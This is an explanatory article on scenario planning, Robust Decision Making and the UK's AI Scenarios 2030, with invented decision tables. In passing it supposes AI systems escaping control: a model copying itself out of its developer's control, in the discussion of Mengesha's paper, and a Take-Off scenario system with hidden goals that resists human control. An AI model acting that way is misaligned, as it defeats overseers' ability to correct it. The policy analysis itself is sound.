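# Scenario-based planning for responses to advanced AI

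## Scenarios, impact models and rules for choosing under uncertainty

Scenario-based planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe several ways events could unfold, list the actions open to them, and work out how each action would fare in each case. Oil companies, armies, water agencies and climate researchers have used versions of it for decades. Governments, international bodies and research groups now apply it to advanced AI. Future systems could range from little better than those of the mid-2020s to better than people at most or all mental work. Possible responses range from taxes and public investment to emergency powers.

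### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, such as "There is a 70 per cent chance that unemployment will pass 8 per cent by 2030." In 2030 anyone can check whether unemployment has passed 8 per cent. That single result cannot show whether 70 per cent was the right probability, but a long record of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

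A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to prepare. It does not become wrong just because events take another course. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites an early definition by Kahn and Wiener, who described a scenario as an invented chain of events that directs attention to causes and to the points where someone has to decide. The paper also lists the tests that practitioners apply. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand and challenging to what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, rather than being variations on one base case.

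A scenario counts as plausible if nobody can prove it impossible, even if some participants think it exceedingly unlikely. Lempert, Popper and Bankes explain this standard in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study from the American research institute RAND.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, follows this practice. It describes four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress slows, AI systems handle well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. If it continues, they do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, and if it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The paper gives no probabilities, and the experts consulted had little confidence in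 their ability to predict the pace. Its evidence stops at October 2025, and AI has since passed the level at which progress stops in the stalled scenario, so scenarios can go out of date even when they aren't meant as predictions. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, carries the same disclaimer, "not predictions".

The technique began in military planning. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, then a young analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. Royal Dutch Shell ran its first scenario exercise in 1967, and its 1972 scenarios made the method famous. They ranged from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. In the standard account, which Abdelwahed and colleagues repeat, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption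 when the 1973 embargo began.

Pierre Wack, Shell's chief scenario planner, claimed that the scenarios had let the company foresee the oil price rise. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats that claim as part of a mythology that grew up in management writing. It also finds that Shell used scenarios to influence how others saw the future, sending the first batch to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Other planners have been open about such aims. The Global Scenarios Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, wrote its scenarios to argue for specific near-term steps towards sustainability. Readers of any scenario set therefore have some reason to ask who wrote it and what they wanted done.

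### Deep uncertainty

Planners usually leave out probabilities because they think any numbers they gave would be made up. A casino can calculate the odds on a roulette wheel from its design, and an insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from past claims. For a technology without precedent, planners have neither a known mechanism nor past cases to work from.

Lempert and colleagues call a situation deeply uncertain when analysts do not know the causal model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, or when the parties to a decision cannot agree on them. Planning for AI can involve all three kinds of uncertainty at once. Economists may disagree about whether a system that can do an accountant's work will replace accountants or make them more productive. Researchers may give very different odds of such a system arriving by 2030. People who agree on both points may still differ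 over how much lost employment they would accept in return for faster medical research.

Expert judgement does not easily fill the gap. Lempert and colleagues point out that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. When many parties share a decision, each also has a motive to favour probabilities that support the policy it already wanted.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) use "deep uncertainty" more narrowly, as a synonym for ambiguity. They mean that a decision maker can list the possible states of the world but puts no probability distribution on them. The difference matters in practice because a method that works without probabilities may still depend on everyone accepting one causal model and one measure of harm.

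### Futures, responses and the model between them

Any scenario-based plan has a set of scenarios, a list of response options and an impact model. A response option is something that a government, company or international body could do. An impact model is any rule that gives the outcome of a particular response in a particular scenario. It may be a system of equations, a statistical fit to past data, or an expert's rating on a scale from one to five. Officials who discuss what a law would do if AI progress sped up are also using an impact model, but others can't inspect it because it is only in their heads.

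RAND analysts sort the same material under the letters XLRM. X stands for the exogenous uncertainties, which decision makers cannot control, L for the policy levers, which they can, and R for the relationships, which are the impact model. M stands for the measures by which people judge the results. Planners can easily pass over the last of these. An impact model has to produce its outcomes in some unit, and whoever picks national income over jobs, or jobs over lives, has already settled part of the question. (Lempert and colleagues reserve the word "scenario" for a future combined with a strategy. The OECD and British sets use it for the future alone, which is the commoner habit.)

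*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a dispute over terrorism insurance that shows how much can depend on the impact model. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to compensate them for very large losses if they resumed. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

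RAND's analysts varied that payment from 0 to 100 per cent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other uncertain quantities, and ran their model over thousands of combinations. They used Robust Decision Making, a method that tests policies in very many futures to find where they fail. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, the opposite of the two agencies' result, which had depended on one guess about how politicians would behave.

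### An invented example

Even when planners agree on an impact model, they need a rule for choosing a response. In this example, a government considers three scenarios for AI progress (slow, continued and take-off). It can wait, prepare broadly (by training inspectors and rehearsing emergencies, say) or restrict AI development early. The numbers that follow are invented losses on an arbitrary scale, so smaller is better.

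| Response | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Prepare broadly | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Restrict early | 40 | 30 | 35 |

Decision theorists call this a state-consequence matrix. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) stresses how much work it takes to build one. Somebody has to think of the options, divide up the possible futures and fill in the cells before any formal rule can apply.

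It is uncontroversial to rule out dominated options, meaning any that another option matches in every scenario and beats in at least one. No option here is dominated, because waiting is best if progress is slow, preparing is best if progress continues, and restricting is best in a take-off. The government therefore has to accept a worse result in some scenarios to get a better one in others.

The **expected loss** rule weights each loss by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results. Suppose the government gives the slow scenario a probability of 0.80, the continued one 0.15 and the take-off 0.05.

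- Wait: 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 0 + 6 + 5 = 11
- Prepare broadly: 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 8 + 3 + 3 = 14
- Restrict early: 0.80 × 40 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 35 = 32 + 4.5 + 1.75 = 38.25

Waiting is the better choice, though not by a large margin. If six percentage points of probability move from slow to take-off, making the probabilities 0.74, 0.15 and 0.11, waiting and preparing tie at 17. Any further shift in that direction makes preparing the better choice.

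**Worst case.** The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the row whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100 for waiting, 60 for preparing and 40 for restricting, so under this rule the government should restrict. Its worst outcome is then the slow scenario, where it gives up benefits for nothing. The rule would give the same answer even if the chance of a take-off were one in a million.

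**Minimax regret.** Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, thought the worst-case rule too pessimistic and suggested looking at regret, which is how much worse a response does in a scenario than the best available response would have done. The smallest losses in the three columns are 0, 20 and 35. Subtracting each from the entries in its column gives a table of regrets.

| Response | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
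|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 − 0 = 0 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 100 − 35 = 65 | 65 |
| Prepare broadly | 10 − 0 = 10 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 60 − 35 = 25 | 25 |
| Restrict early | 40 − 0 = 40 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 35 − 35 = 0 | 40 |

The smallest maximum regret, 25, belongs to preparing. Preparing is the best response in only one scenario, but it is never very far behind.

In symbols, let L(a, s) be the loss from response a in scenario s, and p(s) the probability of that scenario. The rules then choose the response a that minimises:

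- expected loss: the sum over s of p(s) × L(a, s)
- worst case: the maximum over s of L(a, s)
- minimax regret: the maximum over s of [L(a, s) − the minimum over b of L(b, s)], where b runs through all the responses, a included

Dominitz and Manski write the same rules in terms of welfare to maximise, which reverses the signs and changes nothing else.

The recommended policy can therefore depend on the choice of rule. Three officials could accept every loss in the table and every probability, calculate correctly, and still recommend three different policies. Decision theory does not determine which rule they should use. Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single optimal way to choose among undominated options, only reasonable ways, and people disagree about which is the most reasonable.

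The list of scenarios can also decide the answer. Without the take-off column, the largest losses are 40, 20 and 40, so the worst-case rule favours preparing over restricting. A planner who drops a scenario as too far-fetched has in effect given it a probability of zero, even in an exercise that supposedly uses no probabilities.

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) compared climate policies using integrated assessment models, which link a technical process such as warming to the economy. They assembled 100 versions from published parts, found the best path of emission cuts for each version, and then tested all 100 paths in all 100 versions. The path with the smallest maximum regret fully decarbonises the economy by 2050. They also calculated the path with the highest expected welfare when every version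 counts as equally likely, which reaches full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much led to roughly four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the maximum regret, of emitting the same amount too little.

Some of the thirty-year difference may come from the menu of policies or the scaling of regret, and only the rest from the rule. The path with the smallest average regret also fully decarbonises by 2050. Yet if every version counts equally, and regret and welfare are in the same units, ranking policies by average regret is the same as ranking them by average welfare, because the best achievable result in each version does not depend on which policy a government picks. (In the invented table, with equal weights, average loss exceeds average regret by 18.3 for every response.) The slower path came from a separate search outside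 the 100 candidates.

### What it would take to calibrate the table

Calibrating an impact model means fitting it to observed outcomes and checking it against them. For the invented table, analysts would first have to define the unit, so that a loss of 40 stood for something countable, such as 4 per cent of a year's national income. They would then need cases in which governments had waited, prepared or restricted under conditions like those of each scenario, with records of what followed. They could fit the model to some of the cases and use it to predict the losses in the rest. If it predicted a loss of 20 for preparing under continued progress, but losses in the remaining cases of that kind clustered around 50, they would have to change the model.

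Evidence of that kind might build up for the slow and continued columns, but there are no past cases for the take-off column. Even where cases exist, more data of the same kind cannot supply all the missing information. As Dominitz and Manski emphasise, nobody can observe what treatment A would have done for those who received treatment B. Similarly, a country that restricts AI early cannot observe what would have happened if it had waited. Analysts have to fill this gap with assumptions, for instance that a neighbouring country which waited was otherwise similar, and the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. An honest calibration may therefore produce a range for some cells instead of a single number.

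Each cell also covers many different futures. Helgeson discusses a simplified planning example for Boston's reservoirs that divides all future climates into two states, one too dry for the existing system to meet its 95 per cent reliability target and one wet enough. Scientists can give more credible probabilities for two broad states than for many narrow ones, but no single reliability figure fits every climate that counts as too dry. The 60 for preparing in a take-off has the same problem, because a five-year take-off and a five-month one are unlikely to cost the same.

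The probabilities need to be checked differently, against the forecaster's record. If the government's forecasters have given many events a 5 per cent chance and about one in twenty of those events has happened, they are calibrated on those questions. Relying on their forecasts of an AI take-off also assumes that their skill carries over to it.

How precise a planner's estimates need to be depends on the decision rule. Under expected loss, waiting remains the best option until its loss in a take-off rises from 100 to 160. Minimax regret tolerates less error. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret only while its loss in a take-off, estimated at 60, stays below 75. If that loss were 80, its regret there would be 45, above the maximum of 40 for restricting, and restricting would become the recommended option. The recommendation would then depend on one estimate, for a scenario on which nobody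 has any data.

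## Robust Decision Making and the proposals to apply it to AI

Robust Decision Making (RDM), the method used in RAND's terrorism-insurance study, suits cases like the take-off column. Its users look for the conditions in which a policy fails and try to design one that holds up better, rather than trying to improve an estimate that nobody can check.

### From prediction to exploration

Robust Decision Making grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about combat simulations. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, while the British task force was sailing south, RAND analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict how the fighting would go. Everyone knew which forces each side had, but the colleagues declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model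 whose predictions nobody could trust.

In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished two uses of models. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system and, once validated, can substitute for it. An exploratory model only shows what would follow from each of many sets of assumptions. An exploratory model of the Falklands campaign might have shown the British, before they chose their ships, that their plan failed whenever Argentine anti-ship missiles worked much better than expected. It could not have predicted whether they would win.

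In a conventional analysis, the parties first agree on how likely each future is, then use those probabilities to rank their options. With RDM, they start with a proposed policy and look for the conditions under which it would fail. People who disagree about the probabilities can often do this together.

### A thousand runs of one policy

In an invented example, a country with 30 million jobs plans a retraining scheme for people whose work AI takes over. Officials and analysts begin by filling in the XLRM list.

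- **Uncertainties (X):** the share of jobs lost in a year (0 to 5 per cent), the share of those people who find new work unaided (30 to 90 per cent), and the number whom the scheme gets back into work (100,000 to 300,000).
- **Levers (L):** the retraining scheme, and a wage subsidy that the government could add to it.
- **Relationships (R):** people left out of work = 30 million × share of jobs lost × (1 − share finding work unaided) − people placed by the scheme, with a minimum of zero.
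- **Measures (M):** the number left out of work, with anything above 300,000 counting as a failure, and the total cost.

A computer then picks a random value for each uncertainty from its range, calculates the result and repeats this 1,000 times. In one run, 4 per cent of jobs (1.2 million) disappear, half of those affected find work unaided and the scheme places 200,000. That leaves 1.2 million × 0.5 − 200,000 = 400,000 people out of work, so the plan fails. In another run, only 2 per cent of jobs disappear and everything else is the same. That leaves 100,000 people out of work, so the plan succeeds.

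The analysts then test the alternative in the same futures. Suppose retraining costs $2 billion, the subsidy costs another $3 billion and raises the share who find work by 20 percentage points, and each person still out of work costs the country $20,000.

| Run | Retraining only | Retraining and subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent of jobs lost | 400,000 out of work, $10.0 billion | 160,000 out of work, $8.2 billion |
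| 2 per cent of jobs lost | 100,000 out of work, $4.0 billion | nobody out of work, $5.0 billion |

Retraining alone has a regret of $1.8 billion in the run with heavy job losses, and adding the subsidy has a regret of $1 billion in the other run. With a thousand such pairs, the analysts could apply minimax regret, but the choice would then depend on one extreme run. RDM studies more often look for the policy whose regret stays below some tolerable level across the widest range of futures.

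### Scenario discovery

Suppose the retraining-only plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 runs. A minister wants to know what those failures have in common, which is hard to see from a list. Scenario discovery is a statistical search for a few simple conditions that pick out most of the failures and few of the successes.

One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around all the runs. It trims a thin slice off one side, for instance the runs with the lowest job losses, choosing whichever slice leaves the highest share of failures in what remains. It repeats this many times, so that the analysts end up with a series of shrinking boxes to choose from. They judge each box by two numbers:

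- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that lie inside the box.
- **Density** is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.

In the example, one box contains the runs in which more than 2.5 per cent of jobs disappear and fewer than 52 per cent of the people affected find work unaided. It holds 180 runs, of which 150 are failures, so coverage is 150 ÷ 200 = 75 per cent and density is 150 ÷ 180 = 83 per cent. This gives the minister a one-sentence scenario that covers three-quarters of the plan's failures.

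The analysts could raise the coverage by loosening the conditions to 2 per cent and 60 per cent. That box holds 300 runs, including 188 of the failures, so coverage rises to 94 per cent, but density falls to 63 per cent because the plan works in over a hundred of those runs. They could also add a third condition, on how many people the scheme places, but this would make the description more complicated. The analysts have to use their judgement to choose among the boxes.

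Hobbs and colleagues described the OECD's four scenarios before anyone had proposed a policy to test against them, whereas scenario discovery produces scenarios after testing a particular policy. A different policy would have different weak points and would need different scenarios.

These percentages depend on the ranges the analysts chose, so they are not probabilities. The plan failed in 20 per cent of runs because the analysts let job losses range from 0 to 5 per cent. Had they chosen 0 to 10 per cent, the same plan in the same world would have failed in about half the runs. A claim that a policy does well "in 90 per cent of futures" has the same limitation. By choosing the ranges and how to sample them, analysts decide how much each kind of future counts, much as a forecaster does by assigning probabilities.

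A safer way to use the result is to ask how likely the failure scenario would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. In the example, adding the subsidy saves an average of about $1.5 billion in runs inside the 180-run box and wastes about $1.8 billion in the others. The two balance when the probability of being inside the box is 1.8 ÷ (1.5 + 1.8), or about 55 per cent. An official who puts that probability at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent can therefore agree not to pay for the subsidy from the outset, at least on grounds of cost. (The averages still depend on how the analysts sampled within each region.)

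The analysts could also use the box to revise the policy, so that the government prepares the subsidy but starts it only if job losses pass 2.5 per cent a year. Planners call such a threshold a trigger. This version has no regret in either of the two runs in the table. The analysts would test it in all the futures again, adding uncertainty about how late the employment statistics arrive, because a subsidy that starts a year after the layoffs could miss most of the people it was for. Lempert and colleagues describe the procedure as a cycle that repeats until the decision makers settle on a robust strategy.

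### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

An early application dealt with climate policy. Economists generally agree that a carbon price should be part of any plan to cut emissions. They are less sure that governments should also subsidise clean technologies, since these subsidies have a mixed record. Robalino and Lempert (2000) studied this question, and Lempert (2002) used work of this kind in *A new decision sciences for complex systems* to argue that analysts can compare policies across large ensembles of computer experiments.

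The study compared four policies: doing nothing, a carbon tax, a technology subsidy, and the tax and subsidy together. Both the tax and the subsidy adjusted to events. The tax rose each year, though no faster than the observed damage from carbon, and returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended permanently once the technology either reached a set market share or failed to reach a minimum share in time.

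The model was agent-based, simulating many separate actors that each followed their own rules instead of using one equation for the whole economy. Each agent was a producer that needed energy and chose between high-, medium- and low-emission technologies. Agents did not know exactly how well a new technology would perform, but they could learn by trying it or by asking others who had. Costs could fall as more agents adopted a technology, so a good one might fail to spread because each agent was waiting for others to adopt it first.

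The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts took a plausible range for each from published economic research and kept only combinations that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. A search algorithm then picked out 1,611 futures that were as different from one another as possible. Although all of them matched the same history, their projected emissions for the mid-twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

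The tax alone and the combined policy consistently beat the other two. Which of them did better depended mainly on five inputs. Four concerned obstacles to the spread of new technology, such as how slowly producers learned from one another, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when both the obstacles and the damage were small, and the combination did best otherwise. When the combination did worse, the gap was small, but the tax alone could fall far behind. While writing up the work, the researchers kept a search algorithm running for plausible futures that contradicted their conclusion, and it found none.

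The study predates scenario discovery, and the researchers found the five inputs by looking for correlations. In 2006 the RAND group made the search for clusters of failures part of the method. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* demonstrates the full sequence on policies to control pollution over the twenty-first century: propose a strategy, find the group of futures in which it is vulnerable, and weigh the cost of hedging against them.

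Water planners have since become some of RDM's main users. For the Colorado River basin, analysts worked out the best set of investments for each of many possible futures. They recommended starting with the projects that appeared in most of those sets and delaying the rest until it was clearer which future was emerging. Researchers have tested parts of RDM in laboratory and field experiments, but it is still unclear how much it improves decisions, and its developers accept that it needs much more evaluation.

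### Proposals for AI

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a completed RDM study of an AI policy. Several people have proposed one, but they differ a good deal in what they would model.

The most ambitious idea is an agent-based model of AI governance as a whole. Its agents would include AI developers, national regulators, international bodies, the public and possibly AI systems. The uncertain inputs would include how fast capabilities improve, the number of secret laboratories, spending on computing power and the public's willingness to resist. The policies to test include licences for developers, compulsory audits, monitoring of the chip supply chain, and firmware that makes AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check them later. The measures of success range from the frequency and severity of accidents to the cost of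 complying with the rules. An optimisation program would search for combinations of policies that do well in the hardest futures, and analysts would retest the best combinations in tens of thousands of other futures.

The uncertainties and policies are fairly easy to list, but the relationships are difficult to specify, and this proposal leaves them nearly blank. Somebody would have to write down how much a licence slows a developer, and how many developers would move abroad or go underground to avoid it. In the carbon-tax study, the researchers could take such rules from decades of work on how technologies spread, and check the results against fifty years of data. Supporters of the AI model reasonably warn against borrowing a standard economic model, because it would assume calm and far-sighted behaviour in a period when people might panic. However, that warning does not provide a rule for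 how people behave when they panic.

A narrower proposal, from 2026, would model practical problems that AI policy groups might face, so that they could test their own plans. For example, a group might have to decide what to recommend if China blockades Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The best recommendation may depend on whether China stops exports, stops supplies going in, or invades. The chip factories might be sabotaged by their owners, defended, captured intact, or left idle because the staff stay at home. The United States might have taken any combination of three steps, or none of them, before the blockade, namely buying its own factories, stockpiling chips, and offering residence to Taiwanese engineers. The Dutch government, which controls exports of the machines that make the chips, might or might not cooperate. These questions alone give 3 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 192 combinations.

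Supporters argue for using a computer because nobody could write 192 careful scenarios by hand. This is reasonable, but many of the 192 will call for the same response, and a planner who understands the problem well might reduce them to five or six without any software. Scenario discovery would help most where nobody can tell in advance which differences matter. Under the plan, one group would build a shared, open model for others to adapt. This would save money, but supporters acknowledge that organisations that now make different mistakes might start making the same ones.

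RDM plays a different role in the proposal in Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Frontier AI safety policies are documents in which AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and don't adequately cover how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. For example, they lack a protocol for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further, or for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories.

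Mengesha takes from RDM the criticism of plans that rest on a forecast. Nothing happens if the parties cannot agree on the forecast, and if they do agree, the plan fails when events turn out differently. Mengesha instead proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside for it. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. Organisations that filed good plans might get access to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their plans might forfeit a bond.

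A minimal version of the registry would require a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It would not need a simulation, and Mengesha does not build one. The registry could show that two agencies were each relying on the other to shut down a data centre, but not whether the shutdown would help, because that requires an impact model.

It might, however, make such a model easier to build. Filed plans would give modellers some evidence of how the main actors intend to behave, instead of a guess like the one about Congress in the terrorism-insurance estimates. The evidence would be imperfect because, as Mengesha notes, organisations may file detailed plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Exercises would expose some of these plans.

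### Working without a trustworthy model

RDM does not require exact numbers, but it still needs a model whose structure is roughly right. Varying an input shows what happens if that input is wrong, but it cannot reveal a cause that the modellers left out. In the retraining example, no run will show mass layoffs cutting the tax revenue that pays for the scheme, because the equation has no term for tax revenue. Similarly, if RAND's analysts had kept the official assumption about Congress, varying everything else would probably have confirmed the official estimate.

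The objection is especially strong for AI. The dispute over whether AI will replace accountants or make them more productive is about which equation to use, so trying more values in one equation will not settle it.

One reply, from Bankes in *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, is to test options against an ensemble of alternative models. Real institutions are open to changes that nobody can forecast, both in their surroundings and in their own resources, so advice to them cannot depend on prediction or on collecting all the relevant information first. For the retraining scheme, one model could have AI replace workers, another could have it raise their output and so the demand for them, and a third could add the fall in spending that follows layoffs. If the scheme failed only in the third, officials would know to look into how layoffs affect spending before committing money.

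Rennels and colleagues did something similar for climate policy, but with components that researchers had been refining for decades. Modellers of AI have much less to draw on. Using several models also gives little protection against an omission they all share. If all three retraining models ignored competition from abroad, their agreement would not be evidence about its effects.

A failure found by a rough model is usually more informative than a success. When a policy fails in some run, people can trace the chain of events and judge whether it could happen in reality. If it could, they have found a possible weakness in the policy, even if the model is crude. Success in every run shows only that the policy survives the futures the model can represent. The same caution applies to the carbon-tax study's search for counterexamples.

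Another reply is to do without a formal model. Steven Popper, one of the developers of RDM, addressed this option in a 2019 paper, *Robust decision making and scenario discovery in the absence of formal models*. A group can do the basic steps on paper. It might choose five yes-or-no uncertainties, which make 32 combinations, and judge whether a policy would succeed in each. Suppose the policy fails in eight, and six of those are among the eight combinations in which AI progress is fast and the government learns of it late. That description then has a coverage and a density of 75 per cent each. Some AI planners already do something close to this when they rate responses against a grid of scenarios.

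Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015), in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?*, go further and consider problems too uncertain and complicated for any realistic mathematical model. They draw on info-gap theory, which measures how wrong a best estimate could be before a choice stopped giving an acceptable result. Where nobody can calculate that margin, they suggest using adaptability as a stand-in and preferring choices that people can change later. By this reasoning, a government unsure about AI might choose a licence that expires after two years over a permanent rule, without modelling either. The advice is less helpful where delay closes off options, as it might in a fast take-off.

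Without a formal model, the impact model also stays in people's heads. This is a bigger problem when the system is too complex for people to foresee what an action would lead to, as is often the case with advanced AI. If AI speeds up AI research, a small early difference in the rate of progress can become a large one within a few years, and a panel may find that hard to estimate unaided. A computer can calculate it easily, but only after somebody has decided how strong the feedback is.

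## The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030*, which GO-Science published in June 2026, gives officials five descriptions of the world in 2030 and a list of questions to ask about any policy. It contains no probabilities or impact model, so officials have to judge for themselves how a policy would fare.

### From 32 combinations to five

The 2026 scenarios revise an earlier set that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared for the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method. Staff consulted more than 70 experts and listed 27 factors that were both important and uncertain. They sorted these into five groups: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each group they described two extreme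 but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 possible combinations.

The team narrowed down the 32 combinations using morphological analysis, a method of checking which values of several variables can occur together. People compare outcomes in pairs instead of judging whole futures. If they decided, for example, that highly capable AI could not coexist with close international cooperation, they could rule out all eight combinations containing that pair. These checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting.

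The team left out eight futures that had passed the consistency checks, so a policy could work in all five published scenarios and still fail in a future the team had judged coherent.

For the 2026 edition, GO-Science kept these uncertainties but separated job losses from AI use, bringing the total to six. It scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, but does not describe a new round of elimination. It rewrote four of the old scenarios and replaced the fifth with a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

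### The five futures

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good news. A 5 for security means that AI systems behave as intended, while a 5 for job displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers. The scores are also relative to what GO-Science thought plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.)

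In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI systems write nearly all code. In fields where a computer can check the answer, they beat experts and complete work that would take an experienced person days. They remain weak at open-ended tasks and original ideas. The two scenarios differ mainly in who has the technology. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, which makes AI cheap for businesses and for attackers. AI systems run cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system completely.

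In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a month or longer. Yet unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth and reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, laws, social habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms use AI mainly to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Two American companies develop the leading systems, much of the profit leaves Britain, and falling wages and employment reduce consumer spending enough to cancel almost all the expected growth.

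In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, after AI research is automated. The British economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and resists human control, but an arms race between the United States and China leads people to dismiss the warnings.

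These economic results are assumptions. GO-Science assumes, for instance, that businesses in Slow Burn adopt AI about as fast as electricity was adopted in the early 20th century. It assumes a pace similar to that of the internet in Open Frontier and of smartphones in Augmented Growth. GO-Science does not use an equation to connect the pace of adoption to unemployment, though it says further modelling is under way.

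### The price of the design

GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope. This saves officials from arguing over probabilities, but it also lets them dismiss an alarming scenario as unlikely. On 30 November 2026 the office of the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the most advanced AI was progressing "much faster than anyone expected", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). However, the government had been publishing scenarios with rapid AI progress since April 2025.

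The scenarios also leave out action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what changes. The 2023 team called this approach "policy off". They accepted that the government was very unlikely to do nothing until 2030, so the scenarios don't show where existing plans would lead. Most of the experts believed that good outcomes would need government action, so the team deliberately included no largely favourable future in the 2023 set. Researchers showed the set to 32 members of the public, who preferred AI Disappoints, in which the technology falls short of expectations.

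The rule is hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, allies including the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners have agreed safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario already includes a British policy. This makes it a poor test of whether Britain should join such an agreement.

Employment policy raises a similar problem. In RAND's XLRM scheme, job losses would normally be a measure of how well a policy works, but GO-Science includes them among the uncertainties, with a fixed score in each scenario. Officials testing a policy to protect jobs therefore have to imagine how far it would change the score, which is what they wanted to find out.

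### Taking a policy through the grid

The Government Office for Science gave officials a grid in the 2023 edition, with a column for each scenario and a row for each of four questions. The 2026 questions are much the same:

- What in this scenario would make the policy easier or harder to deliver?
- Do people in 2030 consider it a success or a failure, and why?
- Who benefits, who does not, and who is worse off?
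- What would the department have to start, stop or change now for the policy to work?

Officials then look for actions that recur across the grid. In the 2026 edition, they also separate the actions they can take themselves from those that depend on others.

Suppose a department proposes to use income tax to pay for a year of retraining, mostly for office work, for anyone who loses a job to AI. The conditions in this table come from the 2026 scenarios, but the verdicts are invented to show how the exercise works.

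| Scenario | Conditions for the scheme | Verdict in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI displaces few people outside junior and routine roles, and few new roles appear | Works on a small scale, with many places unfilled |
| Open Frontier | Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off many staff, who mostly find other work at lower pay | Succeeds only if it leads to better-paid jobs |
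| Augmented Growth | AI companies and their customers create many new jobs | Succeeds, though many trainees would have found work anyway |
| Transformation Economy | Only half of those replaced find work, mainly manual or face-to-face, and income tax receipts fall | Fails, because it trains people for work that AI is taking over and its funding shrinks |
| Take-Off | Only half of those replaced find work, while owners of capital gain most from rapid growth | Fails as designed, although the country could afford a larger scheme |

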